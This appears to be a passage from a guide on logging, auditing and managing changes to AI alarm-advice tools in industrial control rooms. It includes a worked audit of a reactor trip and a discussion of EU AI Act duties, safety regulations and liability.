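Exercises show how often crews catch wrong advice. After a real upset, the plant also has to find out why a particular decision went wrong, and it can do that only if it stored the right information at the time. Auditors can use the same records to judge a year of advice, and engineers can use them to notice when an update has changed how the tool behaves.

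### What to store for each suggestion

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends logging a tool's inputs and outputs with time stamps. It was written by nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). Its example is a tool that predicts maintenance needs. A record of alarm advice also needs to include what the operator saw and did, because the outcome depends on both.

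| Field | What to store | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Alarms and readings as the tool received them, with time stamps | Did the tool have correct data? |
| Software | Versions of the model, prompt, rules and settings | Had this version passed its tests? |
| Documents | Retrieved passages, with revision numbers | Was the procedure current? |
| Display | The suggestion as shown, and the readings on the operator's screen | What could the operator see? |
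| Response | Accepted, rejected or unanswered, with the time and reason | Did the operator check, and how? |
| Action | Commands sent, who sent them, and work done in the field | Did the operator do what the tool suggested? |
| Result | Later readings, any trip, and the cause that maintenance confirmed | Was the suggestion right? |

The historian is a poor substitute for the input field because its data can differ from what the tool received. Many historians save space by storing a reading only when it has changed by a set amount. Readings delayed by a network fault may also reach the historian after the tool has run, so the data later look complete even though the tool ran without those readings.

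Running the tool again later cannot replace a stored copy of its output, because a language model can give different answers to the same input and the supplier may have withdrawn the old model.

CISA also recommends that the AI have its own identity in the logs, distinct from those of users and other machines. If a tool that acts after approval sends commands through the operator's account, the logs won't show whether the tool or the operator closed a valve.

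Saving one hour of data from 500 signals with each suggestion, at one 8-byte sample per second, takes 14.4 megabytes, so 400 suggestions a year need less than 6 gigabytes. Getting the display, the historian and the tool to use the same clock is usually harder than storing the data.

### One audit with a missing field

Suppose the filter on reactor R-3 clogs again one night, and this time the operator accepts the wrong suggestion.

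| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 02:10:00 | High-temperature alarm sounds |
| 02:11:30 | Tool names a failing pump and suggests switching to the standby |
| 02:11:50 | Operator accepts and taps "pressure before filter normal" as the reason |
| 02:12:40 | Standby pump is running |
| 02:20:00 | Reactor trips |
| Next day | Maintenance crew finds the filter clogged |

The auditor first checks the tool's input, which shows a cooling flow 40% below normal. A second meter confirms the reading, and the model is the version that passed the tests. But the tool retrieved revision 4 of the troubleshooting guide, which lists a failing pump as the only cause of low flow. Revision 5 added a blocked filter as another cause in June, but nobody had loaded it into the search index. The auditor runs the stored input ten times with each revision. The tool diagnoses a failing pump all ten times with revision 4 and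 a blocked filter nine times with revision 5, so the old guide very probably caused the wrong diagnosis.

It is harder to establish why the operator accepted the suggestion. The historian recorded a pressure of 5.5 bar upstream of the filter at 02:11:40, well above the normal 4 bar. The operator took 20 seconds, long enough to open the trend. The screen may have shown 5.5 bar, and the operator may have misread it or tapped the reason out of habit. Or the link to the screen may have failed and left an old value of 4 bar on display, while the historian received the correct value by another route.

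The plant stored the suggestion but not the readings on the screen, so the auditor can't tell whether the display had frozen or the operator tapped a reason without looking. The first problem calls for repairing the display and the second for retraining the operator. The operator remembers seeing 4 bar, but that memory may be wrong, since some people in the space-capsule experiments remembered readings that fitted the wrong diagnosis they had accepted. The auditor should report the cause as undecided and ask the plant to start storing the displayed reading and the time of its last update, which would have settled the question.

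### How an auditor reviews a year of advice

Both alarm standards, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, include an audit stage for alarm systems, separate from monitoring, which mostly counts alarms. The auditor checks whether staff follow the plant's alarm philosophy, the document that sets out how the plant manages its alarms, and interviews the people who use the system. The standards were not written for AI advice, so the philosophy should also state the AI tool's permitted role, its test limits and the rules for refusing its suggestions. The auditor can then compare practice with what the philosophy says about the tool. The auditor should be someone who neither chose the tool nor maintains it.

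Suppose the tool made 400 suggestions in a year, and operators accepted 320, rejected 50 and left 30 unanswered. The auditor can read all 80 rejected or unanswered suggestions and a random 60 of the accepted ones. At 20 minutes each, the 140 cases take about 47 hours. If none of the 60 accepted suggestions was wrong, there could still be as many as 14 wrong ones among the 320. The auditor should also read accepted suggestions that led to a trip or a quick reversal, but count them separately, because including them would inflate the random sample's error rate.

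For every case, reviewers should first see only the information the operator had at the time, write down what they would have done, and then look at the result. People who already know that a reactor tripped tend to think the warning signs were obvious.

An auditor can review rejected suggestions to check whether operators had good reasons for refusing them. If a suggestion went unanswered, the auditor needs to know whether the operator saw it, was too busy to respond or had stopped paying attention to the tool. The timing can help, because an operator who left ten suggestions unanswered during one alarm flood was probably too busy, which is a less likely explanation for ten spread over quiet nights.

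The suggestion log contains no entry for an upset the tool missed, so the auditor has to start from other records, such as trips, manual shutdowns, shift notes and repair orders, and look up what the tool did at the times they record. It may have failed to detect the upset, abstained or crashed, or a filter may have blocked its output. To distinguish these cases, the tool must log abstentions and blocked drafts, and send a regular signal that it is running. Alarm counts alone are a poor guide to missed upsets, since a serious grid incident in Australia in June 2023 hardly raised them.

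Interviews should cover every shift, including nights, with no manager present. Asking operators when they last refused a suggestion and what happened afterwards is more useful than asking whether they check the advice, which encourages them to say yes. Interviewers should also have operators demonstrate a check on an old case. If the day shift rejects 15% of suggestions and the night shift 2%, the interviews may show that only the day shift has an engineer to call.

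The auditor tests how the tool handles refusals by rejecting a suggestion on the simulator. The original alarm should stay on the screen, the request for approval should disappear, and the tool should not repeat the suggestion every minute until the operator accepts it. The auditor then traces five real rejections to find out whether anyone read the reasons given and corrected the tool. Finally, the operator switches the tool off to confirm that the alarms, trends and procedures still work.

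The report should go to someone who can suspend the tool, such as the manager responsible for safe operation of the site. It should not go only to the head of the AI project, who has a reason to keep the tool running because stopping it would hurt the project. Shift supervisors should be able to suspend the tool without waiting for a report, but restarting it should require a test and the site manager's approval.

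### Changes that call for a new test

Most plants already have a management of change procedure, in which someone reviews a modification before it takes effect. For an AI tool, the review has to cover more than the software.

| Change | What can go wrong | Before operators see the result |
|---|---|---|
| New model or prompt | The tool gets worse at some faults while its average improves | Replay all test cases, then run in shadow mode |
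| Revised procedure | The search still returns the old steps | Replace the old revision in the index and ask test questions |
| Altered alarm limit or trip point | The tool calculates with the old value | Correct every stored copy and replay the affected alarms |
| New wording or layout on the screen | Operators misread the advice | Try it on the simulator and train each shift |
| Change by the supplier | Nobody at the plant knows about it | Keep the old version until the new one passes |

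Even a small change to a limit can make the tool's advice dangerous if the tool still uses the old value. Tank T-12 has its alarm at 85% and its trip at 95%. If the level rises one percentage point a minute and the process takes two minutes to react, the operator has eight minutes to act after the alarm. If engineers lower the trip to 92%, the operator has only five. If the tool's prompt still contains the old trip point, its draft will still give eight minutes, and an operator who relies on it could act three minutes too late. The tool should read limits from the control system, and the change form should include a field for listing other software that holds a copy.

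Changes by the supplier are the easiest to miss when the model runs on the supplier's computers. The contract should fix the version, require notice before it changes and let the plant postpone the change. CISA says that suppliers should disclose any indication that their AI can give improper advice, and that operators should control whether AI features are on. The plant can also run 30 old cases through the tool every night and compare the diagnoses with the stored ones. The wording may vary, but if six diagnoses change on the same night and nobody at the plant has changed anything, an engineer should call the supplier.

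An urgent security patch may leave no time for a full test. Because the tool only advises, the plant can run for a day with it switched off. Going back to an earlier version also needs a test, because the alarm limits and procedures may have changed since that version was last used.

A plant should withdraw the tool without further discussion after certain events. These include a harmful suggestion on the screen, an alarm that the tool hid or delayed, old data presented as current, a software version nobody can identify, and a failure of the record. For slower declines in the tool's performance, CISA advises operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. For example, a plant might suspend the tool for one unit when its false warnings exceed twice the agreed rate for two weeks.

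The agencies also suggest that plants put recommendations from more passive AI systems through their existing change management process. This works for advice such as replacing a bearing or moving an alarm limit. When an operator has to judge a suggestion within minutes, there is no time for that review, so the plant has to approve the permitted responses in advance.

### The EU AI Act and its postponed dates

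The EU's AI Act is binding law, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching most duties on high-risk systems. One of the two ways a system can count as high-risk is through the list of uses in Annex III. The list includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not include refineries or chemical works, so the same alarm tool could be high-risk in a water network but not in a chemical plant.

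The European Commission's draft guidelines narrow this entry further, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The organisation using the tool must also have been designated a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. It need not reveal its designation to the supplier and can instead demand high-risk compliance in its purchasing documents. A supplier may therefore learn only from a tender that its tool has to meet the stricter rules.

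The other route covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside conformity assessment. These products include pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, both common in process plants. Control-room software sold separately will probably rarely qualify, but an alarm function built into such equipment might.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the duties for both routes. The duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The regulation also moved machinery to a separate regime, under which the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules.

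Tools on the market when the duties start stay exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a plant can buy another copy in 2029 without triggering the duties. Public authorities that use high-risk systems have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives suppliers a reason to leave an old design alone, even where a better model would make fewer mistakes. It is unclear whether replacing the language model in an alarm assistant is a "significant change", and a supplier should settle the question before the update.

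Suppliers and users of any AI tool in a control room, whatever its class, must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The European Union softened this duty in 2026 and no longer requires them to ensure a particular level of knowledge.

### Is an advisory tool a safety component?

According to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, a component can qualify if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. It can also qualify if its failure may endanger them, even if the supplier never intended it for safety. The 2026 regulation excludes systems used solely for aspects of user assistance, optimisation or convenience that are unrelated to safety, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

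Alarm advice is hard to place under these provisions because it assists a user, but the alarm may be there to prevent an explosion. An earlier part of the Act, quoted by the Austrian regulator RTR, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's safety but are not necessary for it to function. An alarm tool is not necessary for the grid to function, but it is disputed whether the tool protects the grid "directly" when an operator has to act on its advice.

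The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of its AI Act help desk, do not resolve it.

| Draft example | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No |
| Warns a grid control centre of a coming outage | No |
| Serves as a pressure sensor in a water monitoring system | Yes |
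| Predicts maintenance of a gas pipeline while separate safety systems stay in place | No |

A tool that flags unusual grid data so that an operator can decide whether to shut down a line fits both of the first two rows. The reason given for the second row is that such a tool only enriches the operator's decision, but the same is true of a tool that supports a decision on grid stability. The draft is also hard to reconcile with its own general rule that, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class.

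The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Until it does, a cautious reading is that a tool is probably not high-risk if it only summarises alarms, leaves the full list in place and has no role in alarms that the safety assessment relies on. A tool that hides or reorders those alarms, or recommends how to respond to them, is much more likely to be high-risk, because its failure could remove a protection. Designing a tool without these functions therefore reduces both the danger and the legal burden.

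Under the draft, sales brochures and statements also count as evidence of a system's intended purpose. If a vendor claims in a brochure that a tool "prevents dangerous overpressure", excluding safety uses in the terms of service will not be enough to keep the tool out of the high-risk class.

A plant can also become the legal provider of a tool it bought if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or uses another system for a new purpose that makes it high-risk. Suppose a designated water company buys software for scheduling pump repairs and connects it to the alarm console to advise on contamination. The company may then have to meet the provider's duties. The original supplier has to provide documentation, details of known failure modes and technical access for testing, unless it clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

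### What Articles 12, 14 and 26 require

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum fields for certain biometric systems but none for infrastructure. A supplier whose log lacks the field missing from the R-3 audit could plausibly claim to comply.

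Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system safely. These abilities are close to what an operator needs to check a suggestion properly, but the article has a large gap because it does not expressly require that the operator have enough time. Effective oversight arguably implies this, since an override after a trip comes too late.

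Under Article 26, the deployer, normally the company that runs the plant, must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to believe the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. An employer must also tell workers before putting a high-risk system into use at the workplace.

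The company must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Six months of logs would not cover a yearly audit, and if a fault occurred every second winter, the records of the previous case would be gone. It makes more sense to keep full records for at least two audit cycles and records of serious upsets for as long as the equipment is in use.

### Binding safety rules outside the AI Act

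A chemical plant outside Annex III still has many similar legal duties. The EU's Seveso III Directive requires the most hazardous sites to have a safety management system with procedures for alarm management, modifications and audits. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) process safety rule requires covered plants to review changes to technology, equipment and procedures before making them, and to audit their compliance at least every three years.

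Neither rule was written with language models in mind. If operators base their response to an alarm on a read-only tool, a new model in that tool affects how they run the process. The plant then has good reason to treat the new model as a change under these rules, even if a supplier argues that it changes nothing in the process.

### Guidance and standards

CISA and its partners describe all actions under their guidance as voluntary, but they are unusually firm that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". That wording leaves room for a model that drafts advice, but this use is harder to justify if operators accept nearly everything it drafts. The agencies also recommend training staff to validate AI output against other sensors or their own senses, and comparing false warnings with how often real faults occur. They note that current international AI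 standards mostly address office and business computing, so a certificate under one of them may have little relevance to a control room.

ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 are voluntary unless a law, permit or contract refers to them. They still carry more weight than most guidance because regulators such as HSE treat the IEC standard as good practice.

The main ISO/IEC document on AI in safety equipment is the technical report *Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024), which contains no requirements. It distinguishes between AI that forms part of a safety function, AI that can affect one indirectly, and AI separated well enough to have no effect. An alarm tool belongs in the second group if its advice can delay the operator's response to an alarm that counts as protection, even if the tool is on a read-only link. ISO and IEC have been preparing a specification, TS 22440, to turn this work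 into requirements.

Nuclear regulators have mostly published plans and principles. In its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes four levels of autonomy, from AI that helps people decide to AI that runs a system without them, and expects that higher levels may need closer scrutiny. In a 2024 joint paper, the Canadian, British and American regulators also considered how serious a failure would be. This is an improvement, because autonomy alone is a poor measure of an advisory tool's risk.

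### Who answers for a wrong suggestion that an operator accepted

The AI Act places duties on suppliers and on the organisations that use their systems, not on the employee at the console. It does not settle who pays after an accident. National law usually makes an employer liable for mistakes its staff make at work, while employment and criminal law determine whether the operator faces personal consequences.

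The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes suppliers easier to sue. It treats software as a product and lets people injured by a defect claim compensation without proving negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and suppliers remain liable for defects introduced by updates they control. The directive does not cover a plant's lost production or damage to property used only for business. Compensation for those losses depends mainly on the contract, which often limits what the supplier has to pay.

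Operators may reasonably complain that they are blamed without having real control. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Elish called this pattern a "moral crumple zone". The person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A light in the control room seemed to show that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the command to close it had been sent. Early accounts stressed the operators' errors, although the instruments had misled them.

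An approval button can create the same situation if operators have 30 seconds to judge a suggestion but the gauge that would show whether it is right is five minutes away. CISA and its partners write that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. Those humans must include the engineers who set the time limit and the manager who approved the tool. The guidance recommends defining everyone's role in advance, so that nobody is confused about responsibility after an incident.

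A plant can fairly hold operators to the standards of their job when they accept a suggestion, but only if conditions allowed them to check it properly. Managers can object that operators will stop checking if they are never held responsible for the suggestions they accept. The plant can put in writing who is responsible for what before the tool goes live.

| What failed | Who should answer for it |
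|---|---|
| The tool named the wrong cause from good data and current documents | Supplier, and whoever approved the tool for this alarm |
| The tool retrieved an outdated procedure | Whoever manages the document index |
| The check needed more time than the operator had | Engineers who designed the check |
| The operator had never practised the fault | Managers responsible for training |
| A trained operator had the decisive reading and enough time, and accepted without looking | Operator, once the plant has ruled out the other causes |

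In the R-3 case, whoever manages the index is responsible for the outdated guide. The plant can't fairly blame the operator for accepting the suggestion, because its record doesn't show whether the screen displayed 5.5 bar or 4 bar. If an incomplete record counted against the operator, the company would have little reason to complete it.
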